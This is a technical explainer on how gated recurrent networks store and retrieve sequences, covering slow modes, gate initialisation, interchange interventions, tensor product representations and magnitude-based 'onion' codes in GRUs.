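"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" tested memory through behaviour by comparing an LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. The comparison grouped closing braces in the Linux code by their distance from the matching opening brace. Up to 20 characters, the LSTM assigned only slightly more probability to the correct brace than the 20-gram model did. Its advantage grew with distance up to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. So the LSTM used information from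 beyond the 20-gram model's reach, but less reliably as the distance increased.

These networks kept simple facts about the text's structure over long distances much more readily than they kept the text itself. When the LSTM failed to predict the letters of a name such as "Mary", it almost always made nearly the same errors the next time the name appeared, even if that was only a few words later. A larger network didn't solve this. The best LSTM had 26 times as many parameters as a small one and made about 44,000 fewer errors on 330,000 test characters, but about 36,000 of the errors it eliminated were ones that a model with at most nine characters of context could have avoided.

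### How gates create slow modes

The half-lives above treat each unit separately, but units also affect one another through the recurrent weights. The Jacobian, $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$, covers both effects. It is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. A small disturbance along one of its eigenvectors keeps its direction during the step and is multiplied by the eigenvalue. If the matrix stayed the same, an eigenvalue of 0.99 would leave 37% of a disturbance after 100 steps. Directions with eigenvalues close to 1 are called slow modes. The state changes little along them at each step, so they can carry information for a long time.

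Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, derive the Jacobian of a GRU. With 1 for overwrite and 0 for keep, it is

$$J_t = D(1-z_t) + D(z_t \odot u'_t)\,U_h\big[D(r_t) + D(h_{t-1} \odot r'_t)\,U_r\big] + D\big((u_t - h_{t-1}) \odot z'_t\big)\,U_z$$

Here $D(v)$ is the diagonal matrix with the vector $v$ on its diagonal, and $u'_t$ is the slope of the tanh in the candidate. The slopes of the gates are $z'_t = z_t(1-z_t)$ and $r'_t = r_t(1-r_t)$, entry by entry. The term $D(1-z_t)$ comes from copying the old state directly. The term with $U_h$ covers the old state's influence on the candidate, including through the reset gate. The term with $U_z$ arises because the old state also helps set the update gate.

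If a unit's update gate is exactly 0, its row of the matrix has a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix therefore has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, whatever the recurrent weights are. If the gate is exactly 1, the direct-copy term and the $U_z$ term both vanish from the row, and only the candidate can carry the old state forward, as in a plain recurrent network.

Can and colleagues calculated where the eigenvalues lie in large networks with random weights and no changing input. When the recurrent weights into the update gates are all zero and the gates share one bias, every gate has the same value, and the eigenvalues spread out around the fraction of its old value that each unit keeps. Larger weights make the gates respond more steeply to the state, so small differences in the state push them towards 0 or 1, and more eigenvalues collect near 1. In the limit of infinitely large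 weights, every gate is fully open or shut, and the share of eigenvalues at exactly 1 equals the share of gates set to keep the old value, which is half when the biases are zero. The LSTM's forget gate has a similar effect.

The reset gate mainly controls the size of the largest eigenvalue, which determines whether disturbances die out or grow. Around a state of all zeros, with constant gates, this size is

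$$(1 - z) + z\,r\,a$$

where $a$ measures the overall strength of the candidate's recurrent weights. The result is below 1 exactly when $ra$ is below 1, whatever the value of $z$. With $a = 1.5$ and $r = 0.5$, for example, disturbances fade. Their half-life is about 5 steps if $z = 0.5$ and about 277 steps if $z = 0.01$. With $a = 3$ they grow, by 25% per step if $z = 0.5$ and by 0.5% if $z = 0.01$. The update gate changes the speed, while the reset gate and the recurrent weights determine the direction.

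Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019) find the same division of roles between the gates by a different method in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*. The update gate changes how fast the state moves without changing its resting points, since the state rests wherever it equals its candidate. The reset gate can change those points. In the random networks of Can and colleagues, steep reset gates increased the largest eigenvalue and could create many unstable resting points, along with chaotic activity. The LSTM's input and output gates also mainly affect the largest eigenvalue.

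Random networks don't show what gates do after training. Can and colleagues ran only a preliminary test of whether slow modes help a network learn. They trained GRUs with 256 units to recognise handwritten digits from images fed in one pixel at a time, 784 pixels in all. Networks that started with steeper update gates learned faster and reached higher training accuracy within 15 passes through the data. Training worked best with $a$ near 2, the value at which $ra$ reaches 1 when the reset gates start at 0.5.

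### Why saturated gates are slow to learn

When a gate has value $s$, its sigmoid has a slope of $s(1-s)$. Every error signal that adjusts the gate's weights is multiplied by this slope, which is 0.25 for a half-open gate, 0.09 for a gate value of 0.1, and about 0.001 for a gate value of 0.001. Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that learning effectively stops once a gate is saturated enough. *Refined Gate* (2020) calls the result gate undertraining.

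The effect depends on what the gate has to learn. Suppose a GRU unit must hold an item for 100 steps, with the same gate value $z$ throughout. A fraction $(1-z)^{100}$ survives, and a small change in the gate's bias alters this fraction at a rate of $100\,z\,(1-z)^{100}$, leaving out the minus sign:

| Update gate, $z$ | Slope of the sigmoid | Effect of the bias on what survives 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
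| 0.5 | 0.25 | about $4 \times 10^{-29}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The sigmoid is steepest when the gate is half open, but a half-open gate gets practically no training signal over 100 steps, because almost none of the item remains to affect the output. The signal is strongest when $z$ is close to $1/100$, one divided by the number of steps. The sigmoid's slope is shallow there, but the bias acts at all 100 steps, which partly makes up for it.

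Learning to open the gate at one particular step has no such compensation. At a gate value of 0.001, the sigmoid's slope is 250 times smaller than at 0.5, so a unit that already holds its value well receives very little gradient for learning when to replace it.

### Starting biases and modified gates

A common remedy is to start the LSTM's forget gate with a bias of 1. The gate then starts near 0.73, which gives stored values a half-life of only 2.2 steps. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, propose setting the bias according to how long the network must remember.

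The same sequence can arrive at different speeds. If every character comes four times in a row, a network should change its state about a quarter as much per step. A constant mixing factor $z$ can handle a constant slowdown, but if the speed varies, $z$ has to depend on the input. The resulting equation is close to the GRU's update. On this account, $1/z$ is roughly the time over which a unit forgets.

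In a test of this argument, networks of 64 units had to output the previous character of a random sequence in which each character was repeated several times. Networks with a constant, learned mixing factor solved the task perfectly when the number of repetitions was fixed, but not when it varied. Gated networks solved both versions. Plain networks did clearly worse even with moderate repetition.

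Chrono initialisation picks a time span $T$ for each unit at random and sets the bias of a GRU's update gate to $-\log(T-1)$. When the gate's other inputs average out to zero, its value is $1/T$. For $T = 100$, the bias is about −4.6. In an LSTM, the forget gate's bias is $\log(T-1)$ and the input gate's is $-\log(T-1)$.

Tallec and Ollivier compared chrono initialisation with the standard bias of 1 in LSTMs. On a task where the network must add two marked numbers from a sequence of 750, it learned seven times faster with chrono initialisation. It was also much better at reproducing ten characters after delays of 500 and 2,000 steps. When the delay varied, chrono initialisation made no difference for delays of up to 500 steps but helped a lot for delays of up to 1,000. The gains on other data were small. Accuracy on digit images with scrambled pixels was 96.3% against 95.4%, and on Wikipedia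 text the network needed 1.37 bits per character against 1.38. The researchers guess that short-range dependencies dominate in text.

*Recurrent neural networks* (2024) still uses chrono initialisation, applying it to a GRU with a chosen range of time scales. If the lower limit of the fraction kept is 0.99, for example, the upper limit is 0.995, and the half-lives run from about 69 to 138 steps. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the paired biases make an LSTM's forget and input gates add up to 1 when the state is zero, as the corresponding factors in a GRU always do. The condition for disturbances to grow then does not depend on the time scale, just as it does not depend on $z$ in the GRU. Training can later change the two gates so that they no longer add up to 1.

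Gu and colleagues found chrono initialisation sensitive to the chosen maximum time span. With a maximum of 1,000 steps, it gives about half the units a time scale above 500 steps and fewer than 1% a time scale below 10. Their method instead draws the forget gate's starting value uniformly between 0 and 1, which requires no maximum. About 10% of units then have a time scale above 10 steps, 1% above 100 and 0.1% above 1,000. Most units respond to recent input, but a large network still has a few with long time scales.

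A better starting point leaves the sigmoid's slope as it was, so Gu and colleagues also change the gate. They add a refine gate $r$ (unrelated to the GRU's reset gate), which adjusts the forget gate $f$ to produce an effective gate

$$g = f + f(1-f)(2r-1)$$

With $f = 0.9$, the refine gate can move the effective gate anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99, so it can extend the half-life from 6.6 steps to 69. Setting both the forget and refine gates to 0.94 also gives an effective gate of 0.99, and each needs an input of only about 2.8, whereas a single gate needs 4.6 to reach the same value. The slope improves less: at $f = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, the effective gate has a slope of 0.018 with respect to the forget gate's input, compared with 0.0099 for an ordinary gate at 0.99.

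Gu and colleagues report that LSTMs with both changes reached nearly binary gate values and solved synthetic memory tasks that were extremely hard for ordinary LSTMs. They also report consistent improvements in language modelling and reinforcement learning.

*Refined Gate* adds the input to the gate's output, or multiplies the two, which gives the signal a path around the sigmoid. The result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so this can help other gates but doesn't work for those that directly multiply the old state to hold its value. If such a gate multiplied the state by 1.1 at each step, the state would grow nearly 14,000-fold over 100 steps.

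### From gate values to stored content

Gate values can show when a unit was able to keep something, but two units with identical gate values may hold different things because their candidate values differ. For example, if both units' gates open only at full stops, one unit may store whether the sentence was a question and the other whether it contained a name.

A count of saturated steps is not enough to determine how long a unit keeps its content. Suppose an update gate is at 0.001 for 99 steps out of every 100 and at 0.9 for the remaining one. It counts as shut 99% of the time, but only about 9% of a stored value survives each cycle. Multiplying the fractions kept at successive steps, as the write weight does, gives the right answer, while averaging over time loses the order of events. This may be part of why Hupkes and colleagues found the gate counts of their arithmetic GRUs so hard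 to interpret.

LSTMs pose a further problem because a cell can keep its old content and add new content in the same step. With the forget gate at 1, the input gate at 0.1 and the candidate value at 0.5, a cell that starts at 0 reaches 1.0 after 20 steps. The cell has erased nothing, but its final value isn't enough to work out what was added at each step.

A unit can also hold a value with its gate wide open. Suppose the update gate is 1 at every step and the candidate is $\tanh(2h_{t-1})$. If the unit is at 0.96, the candidate is also 0.96, so the unit keeps overwriting itself with the same value. The same happens at −0.96, and small disturbances from either value die out. Jordan and colleagues show that a single GRU unit can have two stable states of this kind, and two independent units can have four. Because the recurrent weights maintain the value, someone looking only at gate statistics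 would conclude that the unit has no memory. A unit with a nearly shut gate can instead hold any value between −1 and 1, but that value drifts.

Finding out what a unit holds therefore requires a probe, and finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention. For example, the coloured text shows that the quotation cell's value follows the quotation marks, and the comparison with the 20-gram model shows that the LSTM as a whole can track distant braces. Neither result establishes that the network relies on this cell to predict a closing quotation mark. An interchange intervention could test that by copying the cell's value from a passage inside quotation marks into one outside them.

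## Separate directions for each position

A GRU can store a sequence by giving each position its own group of units. Every group's update gates start open, so each new token overwrites the previous one. The first group's gates close after the first token, the second group's after the second, and so on. Each group then keeps the last token it received.

The write weights show what each group ends up with. Here are three groups reading three tokens, with gates that are either fully open (1) or fully shut (0):

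| | Gate at step 1 | Gate at step 2 | Gate at step 3 | Final write weights of tokens 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Group 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Trained gates don't quite reach 0 or 1. If an open gate has a value of 0.95 and a shut one 0.02, group 2 ends with weights of 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02, so it still holds almost entirely the content from step 2. Longer sequences lose more of the early content. With nine tokens, group 1 has to stay shut for eight steps, and the weight of its first step falls to 0.81.

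For this to work, the gates must depend on the position and not on the token. If the tokens are random, the input carries no information about position, so the hidden state must contain some kind of count. After a four-token sequence, the groups for positions 5 to 9 are also still open and hold copies of the content from step 4, which must not affect the output.

Testing whether a group of units holds only one token requires an intervention, because even with a neat gate pattern, the content the group freezes can also depend on earlier tokens.

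### Single-token swaps in the repeat task

Csordás and colleagues looked for this scheme in GRUs trained on the repeat task. Each sequence had a random length of up to nine tokens, and any of the 30 symbols could occur more than once. A special marker after the last token started the output phase, in which the network received each output token as its next input. The network used the same weights for reading and writing, and only errors in the output phase counted towards the training loss. The researchers trained five GRUs at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 units, using 1 million sequences for training and 5,000 others for testing.

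They then ran distributed alignment search on the state at the end of the input. Each position had a 50% chance of being included in a swap, and a swap counted as a success only if the whole output sequence was right. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column is for a second test, in which each subspace may hold two adjacent tokens.

| Units | Sequences repeated correctly | Single-token swaps that worked | Token-pair swaps that worked |
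|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the GRUs with 1,024 units, every position has its own subspace, and replacing the contents of that subspace replaces the token at that position in the output. The same is mostly true at 512 units, though the result varied between runs (standard deviation 0.08). At 128 units, single-token swaps worked only 1% of the time, which doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that this size also has a subspace for each position.

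The score counts an output as correct only if every token is right, which matters for the GRUs with 256 units. If each token's swap worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, swapping four tokens at once would produce a fully correct output only 41% of the time. A score of 0.18 could therefore come from subspaces that work fairly often. This is less likely for the smaller GRUs, whose scores are near zero. On the same assumptions, a score of 0.01 would mean that each token's swap works only about 32% of the time.

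Csordás and colleagues plotted the gates of a 1,024-unit GRU across the input phase and found what the scheme predicts. The gates close sharply, different units freeze at different positions, and this pattern is the same for every input. Each subspace should then consist of whole units rather than rotated directions. The swaps can't confirm this, because the search learns a rotation and would succeed for any arrangement of separate subspaces. But they provide evidence, which the plot does not, that the frozen content controls the output.

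However, these large networks also fit a description in which positions share directions and are distinguished by magnitude. An edit based on this description also works about 95% of the time at 512 and 1,024 units. The researchers suggest that this edit can roughly approximate the real gate pattern because the gates close in order. In the GRUs with 48 and 64 units, only the magnitude-based edit works.

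### Pairs of adjacent tokens

The GRUs with 128 and 256 units repeat their sequences perfectly but mostly fail the single-token test. Csordás and colleagues therefore tested whether each subspace holds a pair of adjacent tokens. For the sequence F D K, one subspace would hold (F, D) and the next (D, K). To change D, we have to replace both subspaces with those from a source sequence. That sequence must have the same neighbours, F and K, or the swap would change those as well. They changed only one token at a time because with more changes, most of the state would come from the source, making the test too easy.

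Any network that passes the single-token test will also pass this one, because the pair swap replaces the same subspaces and more. So the scores of 1.00 at 512 and 1,024 units are not evidence that those networks store pairs. The informative results are at 256 units, where the score rises from 0.18 to 0.97, and at 128 units, where it rises from 0.01 to 0.54. Some of the increase may come from changing one token instead of half of them.

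Pairs would be useful to a network that receives its last output as input. After outputting D, the network would find the stored pair that begins with D and output the second member, K. It wouldn't need to track its position in the sequence.

This lookup fails when a token repeats. In F D K D R, the pairs (D, K) and (D, R) both begin with D, so the last output doesn't determine which one comes next. With 30 symbols, about a third of the sequences in the task contain a repeated token, as do about three-quarters of the nine-token sequences. The 128- and 256-unit GRUs get these sequences right too, so they must also keep track of position somehow. Csordás and colleagues conclude that another mechanism is involved but don't identify it.

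The pair result has a simpler explanation that requires no lookup. Suppose a group's gate is still partly open at token 3, with a value of 0.4, and drops to 0 after that. The group ends with write weights of 0.6 for token 2 and 0.4 for token 3. Single-token swaps fail because replacing the group's content always brings in both tokens from the source. Pair swaps succeed because the source has the same neighbours. The test therefore can't distinguish a network that stores pairs as units from one in which neighbouring tokens overlap. Results from 64-unit GRUs that never receive their own output give the overlap explanation some support. These networks have nothing to match a pair against, but pair swaps still work 95% of the time in them, compared with 37% for single-token swaps.

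### Tensor product representations

Separate groups of units are one case of a more general scheme, the tensor product representation. Paul Smolensky proposed it in 1987 as a way to build symbolic structures, such as lists and sentences, into neural networks. It treats a structure as a set of items (fillers), each of which occupies a position (a role), and gives every filler and every role a vector of its own. Multiplying each entry of the filler's vector by each entry of the role's vector gives a grid of numbers that represents that item in that position. The representation of the whole sequence is the sum of these grids:

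$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th item, $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $\otimes$ is the multiplication just described. The operation vec flattens the grid into one long vector, which the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ convert into a hidden state of the right size.

Take the three letters C A B, with letter vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). Adding up the letter vectors alone gives (2, 2), and so does B A C, so the order is lost. Now let the role vectors be (1, 0, 0) for the first position, (1, 1, 0) for the second and (1, 1, 1) for the third. The sum for C A B is

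$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\2&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For B A C, the top row would be 2, 2, 1. To recover the second letter, we multiply the grid by (0, 1, −1), a vector whose dot product is 1 with the second role vector and 0 with the other two. This subtracts the third column from the second and leaves (1, 0), the vector for A. As long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, this step, called unbinding, recovers every letter exactly.

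The role vectors determine the geometry. With the roles (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each letter gets its own column, as in the scheme of separate groups. If the roles are the single numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16, the sum is (1.4, 1.16). All three letters share the same two dimensions, and only their sizes mark their positions. This is a magnitude code, and unbinding can't separate the letters. The formula covers both arrangements, so a network that fits it may be using either.

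### Fitting the formula to trained networks

Smolensky suggested in 1990 that networks might learn such representations without being built for them. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), Monner and Reggia were the first to look for learned item-and-role structure, in a simplified LSTM in 2012, but their analysis was specific to that design. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations*, by McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky (2019), introduced a general method and applied it to recurrent networks trained on artificial sequences and to models that produce sentence vectors. In 2020, Soulos and others extended the method so that the fitted model could find its own roles, and used the result to edit a network's state.

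This method, called DISCOVER in the 2026 paper, applies to a network with an encoder that turns the input into a vector and a decoder that produces the output from that vector. The researcher freezes the network, records the encoder's final state for many inputs, and chooses a role scheme. Gradient descent then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to minimise the mean squared error between the formula's output and the recorded states. Finally, the researcher replaces the encoder's state with the formula's vector and runs the decoder as usual. The substitution accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the decoder still gets the entire output right.

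McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes. For C A B they assign these roles:

| Scheme | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | first | second | third |
| From the right | third from last | second from last | last |
| From both ends | first and third from last | second and second from last | third and last |
| By neighbours | between the start and A | between C and B | between A and the end |
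| No positions | present | present | present |

Counting positions from both ends gives a letter a different role whenever the sequence length changes, so the first letter of a three-letter sequence and the first letter of a four-letter sequence count as different positions.

Their networks read between one and six letters, which could repeat, and had to copy, reverse, or interleave them. Interleaving meant taking letters alternately from the start and the end, so Q M Z V R became Q R M V Z. For each task they trained ten GRUs on 50,000 sequences, along with ten networks of each of three non-recurrent designs. All learned their tasks almost perfectly. Fitting five schemes to each of the 120 networks gave 600 fits.

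For the GRUs that reversed sequences, counting positions from both ends gave a substitution accuracy of at least 99.98% in all ten runs. Counting from the right did nearly as well, and counting from the left did poorly. A network that reverses a sequence outputs the last letter first, so it makes sense that it marks positions by their distance from the end. For copying networks, counting from the left generally worked better than counting from the right, and for most interleaving networks neither direction alone was enough. Counting from both ends gave an average accuracy above 99% for every combination of task and design except a modified transformer on the reversal task (97.3%).

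A good fit depends on more than how many adjustable numbers the formula has. The neighbour scheme has 729 possible roles, but it did worse in every case than counting from both ends, which has only 21. Counting from the left and counting from the right use the same number of roles, but they often gave very different results. The scheme without positions failed on all three tasks, but it worked well when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort the letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

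### What a successful fit establishes

High substitution accuracy means the formula reproduces everything the decoder needs. The formula sums one fixed vector for each item-role pair, so high accuracy also means each item contributes to the state in nearly the same way whatever the other items are. This result is informative because few of the functions a GRU could compute have this property.

A good fit doesn't establish which roles the network uses, because a rich scheme may also fit a network that uses a simpler one. For example, a scheme that counts positions from both ends can fit any network that counts only from the left, by ignoring the count from the right. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that several other proposals for combining vectors are special cases of the same formula. They don't claim that the network carries out the multiplication in the formula. In a GRU,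 gates that weight the content from each step differently could produce the same sums.

Replacing the whole state also doesn't show that its parts work separately, so McCoy and colleagues tested this by editing single items. To change the last letter of W X C to D, they took the GRU's actual state, subtracted the formula's vector for C in that position and added its vector for D. A reversing network should then output D X W. These edits worked almost every time in the GRUs on all three tasks. Unlike an interchange intervention, the edit needs no second input, because the formula supplies the vectors. It also doesn't need separate subspaces, since it works even if every contribution uses the same directions. Copying a subspace from another input would then carry other items along.

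Another weakness is that the formula could fit by memorising an unrelated vector for each combination of letter and position, such as C in third position. McCoy and colleagues checked this by leaving some combinations out of the fit (though the GRU had seen them in training) and then testing sequences that contained them. If the vectors were unrelated, the best available strategy would be to work out which letters are left over and place them at random in the empty positions. With three missing combinations, this succeeds one time in six. The fits for GRUs did clearly better than this on average when several combinations were missing, although the results for some networks varied a lot between runs.

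### A comparison of plain and gated networks

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied the same formula to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, each with 256 units. They trained one network of each type to copy sequences of exactly six tokens, drawn from a set of 20, and another to reverse them. All six networks reached perfect accuracy. Because the sequence length was fixed, counting positions from the left or from the right was equivalent, so they used only one scheme. For LSTMs, they fitted the hidden state and the cell state together.

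The table also gives the share of the state's variance that the formula reproduces. For the last column, Zhang and McCoy ran a separate fit that left out one token for each position, such as token 2 in first position, and measured substitution accuracy on sequences containing the omitted combinations.

| Network | Task | Substitution accuracy | Variance reproduced | Accuracy with unseen combinations |
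|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Copy | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Plain | Reverse | 100% | 83.3% | 100% |
| LSTM | Copy | 100% | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| LSTM | Reverse | 99.98% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| GRU | Copy | 99.9% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| GRU | Reverse | 99.96% | 93.1% | 91.0% |

The formula can miss some of the variance without causing decoding errors. In the plain network that reverses sequences, it misses about 17% of the variance, but the decoder makes no mistakes without that part.

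The GRUs perform worst on unseen combinations. Zhang and McCoy write that accuracy stays above 90% for gated networks, but they report 82.3% for the copying GRU. That figure still shows that most of the structure carries over, because each of these sequences contains at least one combination left out of the fit.

They also tested directly whether the tokens' contributions add up. If they do, changing the second token from 1 to 5 should shift the state by the same vector whatever the other tokens are. In an example shortened to three tokens, the state for 2 1 7, minus the state for 3 1 0, plus the state for 3 5 0, should be close to the state for 2 5 7. Across the trained networks, the state calculated this way was closest to that of the predicted sequence 99.2% of the time. A network that stored adjacent tokens as indivisible pairs should do badly on this test, because the effect of changing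 a token would depend on its neighbours. The high match rate therefore favours the overlap explanation of the pair result, though the networks of Csordás and colleagues had more symbols and longer sequences to store, and may have solved the problem differently.

Adding up is not the same as being separable, however. Zhang and McCoy trained a linear probe for each position on the final state of the same networks. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. For the GRUs, the probes scored as follows:

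| Position of the token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying GRU | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Reversing GRU | 58.7% | 85.8% | 91.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |

For the plain networks, every probe scored at least 99.8%. The reversing GRU always outputs the first token correctly, so its state must contain that token, yet a linear probe gets it wrong about four times in ten. Zhang and McCoy also built probes from the fitted formula by unbinding, with no further training, and their probe for the first token did no better, scoring 57.3%. The formula matches this GRU's state closely enough for nearly perfect output, but its roles don't give the first token a direction of its own that a probe could use. Five passes through the data with a single learning rate may not have produced the best trained probes, although the same settings were good enough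 for the plain networks.

In both GRUs, the hardest tokens to read are those the network outputs towards the end, which are the first input tokens when it reverses the sequence and the last when it copies it. Fully separate subspaces would not explain this. It would make sense if the tokens partly shared directions and those due later had smaller magnitudes, so that the tokens due earlier obscured them.

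## Marking position by magnitude in shared directions

GRUs with 48 and 64 units repeat at least 95% of their sequences correctly, but replacing one position's subspace almost never produces the right output. Csordás and colleagues propose that all positions in these networks share the same directions. A token adds a vector in the same direction wherever it appears, and only the vector's size depends on the position, with the first token's vector being the largest. They call this an onion representation because the network has to remove the outermost layer before it can read the next one.

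The idea that a GRU could mark position by magnitude in shared directions came from observing its gates. In a GRU with 1,024 units, different units freeze at different positions, whereas in a GRU with 64 units, all the update gates close a little further with each token.

### How closing gates set the sizes

Suppose each token's write weight should be a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous token's. The update gate at step $t$ then has to be

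$$z_t = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{t-1}}$$

For $\gamma = 0.4$, the first four gate values are 1, 0.286, 0.103 and 0.039. The write weights develop as follows:

| After step | Update gate | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.286 | | |
| 3 | 0.103 | 0.641 | 0.256 | 0.103 | |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.616 | 0.246 | 0.099 | 0.039 |

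Each new gate shrinks everything already in the state by the same factor, so the ratios between stored tokens don't change. For a ninth token, the gate would have to be about 0.0004.

Constant gates produce the opposite order. For example, a gate of 0.5 at every step gives the four tokens weights of 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the latest token dominates. This would suit a network that has to reverse the sequence. Gates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 give every token a weight of 0.25, so the weights contain no information about order. The first token dominates only if the gates close faster than that.

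This arithmetic leaves out the candidates' dependence on the old state, so a token's actual contribution in a trained GRU can differ from its write weight. The state must also contain some kind of count to control the gates, as it must with separate groups of units.

### Reading the tokens back

When the output phase starts, the output layer picks the token that is most prominent in the state. The network receives this token as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves the next token as the largest. For the sequence D F D K, with sizes of 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064, this goes as follows:

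| Output so far | Size of D | Size of F | Size of K | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.16 | 0.4 | 0.064 | D |
| D | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.064 | F |
| D F | 0.16 | 0 | 0.064 | D |
| D F D | 0 | 0 | 0.064 | K |

The repeated D causes no difficulty, whereas a lookup based on pairs of adjacent tokens would fail on it.

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that works in exactly this way. It has a memory vector $h$ and a separate number $s$ for the current scale, and updates the memory with

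$$h_{t+1} = h_t + s_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token. The scale starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.4 at each step. When the output begins, it switches to −1 and shrinks again in the same way, so the model subtracts each token at the size at which it added it. Training adjusts only the token vectors and the output layer. All five trained copies reached perfect accuracy on the validation sequences.

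The factor has to be below 0.5 to guarantee the correct order when tokens repeat. At 0.4, the later tokens add up to at most two-thirds of the size of the current one, even if they are all the same symbol. At 0.6, the sequence F K K K would give F a size of 1 and K a size of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, so the model would output K first.

The toy model proves that the scheme can work, but it does not prove that a GRU uses it. The toy model keeps the scale outside the memory, while a GRU has to fit the scale and the memory into one vector. Csordás and colleagues edited and probed the trained GRUs' states at the end of the input, but they did not trace how the GRU's weights carry out the subtraction.

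### Editing one token at the right size

If the proposal is correct, changing a token requires only the old token's vector, the new token's vector and the size for that position. Csordás and colleagues therefore change the token at position $j$ with

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

The intervention learns a vector $e$ for each token, separate from the GRU's own input vectors. It also learns $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$, which have one entry per unit, so each unit can have its own rate of decay. For example, if $g = 2.5$, $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\beta$ and $b$ are zero, the first token's vector is multiplied by 1, the second by 0.4, the third by 0.16 and so on. Changing F D K to F R K then means adding $0.4(e_R - e_D)$ to the hidden state.

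The edited state led to the correct output 83% of the time at 48 units and 87% at 64 units. Swapping the subspaces for pairs of adjacent tokens, which also changes one token at a time, worked 1% of the time at both sizes. The comparison with single-token swaps is less fair, because those swaps replaced about half the tokens at once.

For a 64-unit GRU, the edit learns 30 token vectors and four scaling vectors, a total of 2,176 parameters. Learning a separate vector for each of the 30 tokens at each of the nine positions would require 17,280. The edit's success with so few parameters means that one rule for changing magnitude with position covers most of what the GRU does.

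As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, and accuracy fell to 21%. With these values, the formula becomes $s_j = g + b + j$, which still changes with position, but only in equal steps that are the same for every unit. The drop is therefore evidence that the sizes don't follow such a simple straight line, but weaker evidence that they depend on position at all.

Csordás and colleagues show that this edit is equivalent to an interchange intervention on the magnitude code. If the state is a sum of scaled token vectors from a fixed list, copying the vector for R from another sequence is the same as taking it from the list. But the list is part of the intervention, not the GRU. If the GRU stored R slightly differently after D than after F, the edit would use a compromise between the two, which may account for some of its failures. The GRU's own mistakes (3% of sequences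 at 64 units) account for others.

### What the probes recover

Probes fitted to the final states of the 64-unit GRUs gave a similar picture. These are the shares of sequences that each probe recovered completely:

| Probe | Whole sequences correct |
|---|---|
| Linear, all positions at once | 0.01 |
| One extra hidden layer, all positions at once | 0.04 |
| New GRU that doesn't receive its own output | 0.25 |
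| New GRU that receives its own output | 0.98 |
| Subtracting probe | 0.97 |

The subtracting probe follows the proposed decoding procedure. It uses a small classifier to identify the most prominent token, subtracts that token's vector scaled to the size for the current position, and applies the same classifier to what remains.

A sufficiently deep decoder could read an onion representation without feedback, although Csordás and colleagues conclude otherwise. The subtracting probe's feedback comes from its own output, so its only input is the state. A deep enough network could take the same input and perform the same steps internally, by finding the largest token, looking up its vector and subtracting it. The score of 0.25 shows that a GRU of this size did not learn to do so.

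Neither the edit nor the subtracting probe is specific to the magnitude code, because both also work on networks that store tokens differently:

| GRU | One-position swap | Magnitude edit | Linear probe | Subtracting probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 units, with feedback | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 64 units, with feedback | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 1,024 units, with feedback | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
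| 64 units, without feedback | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

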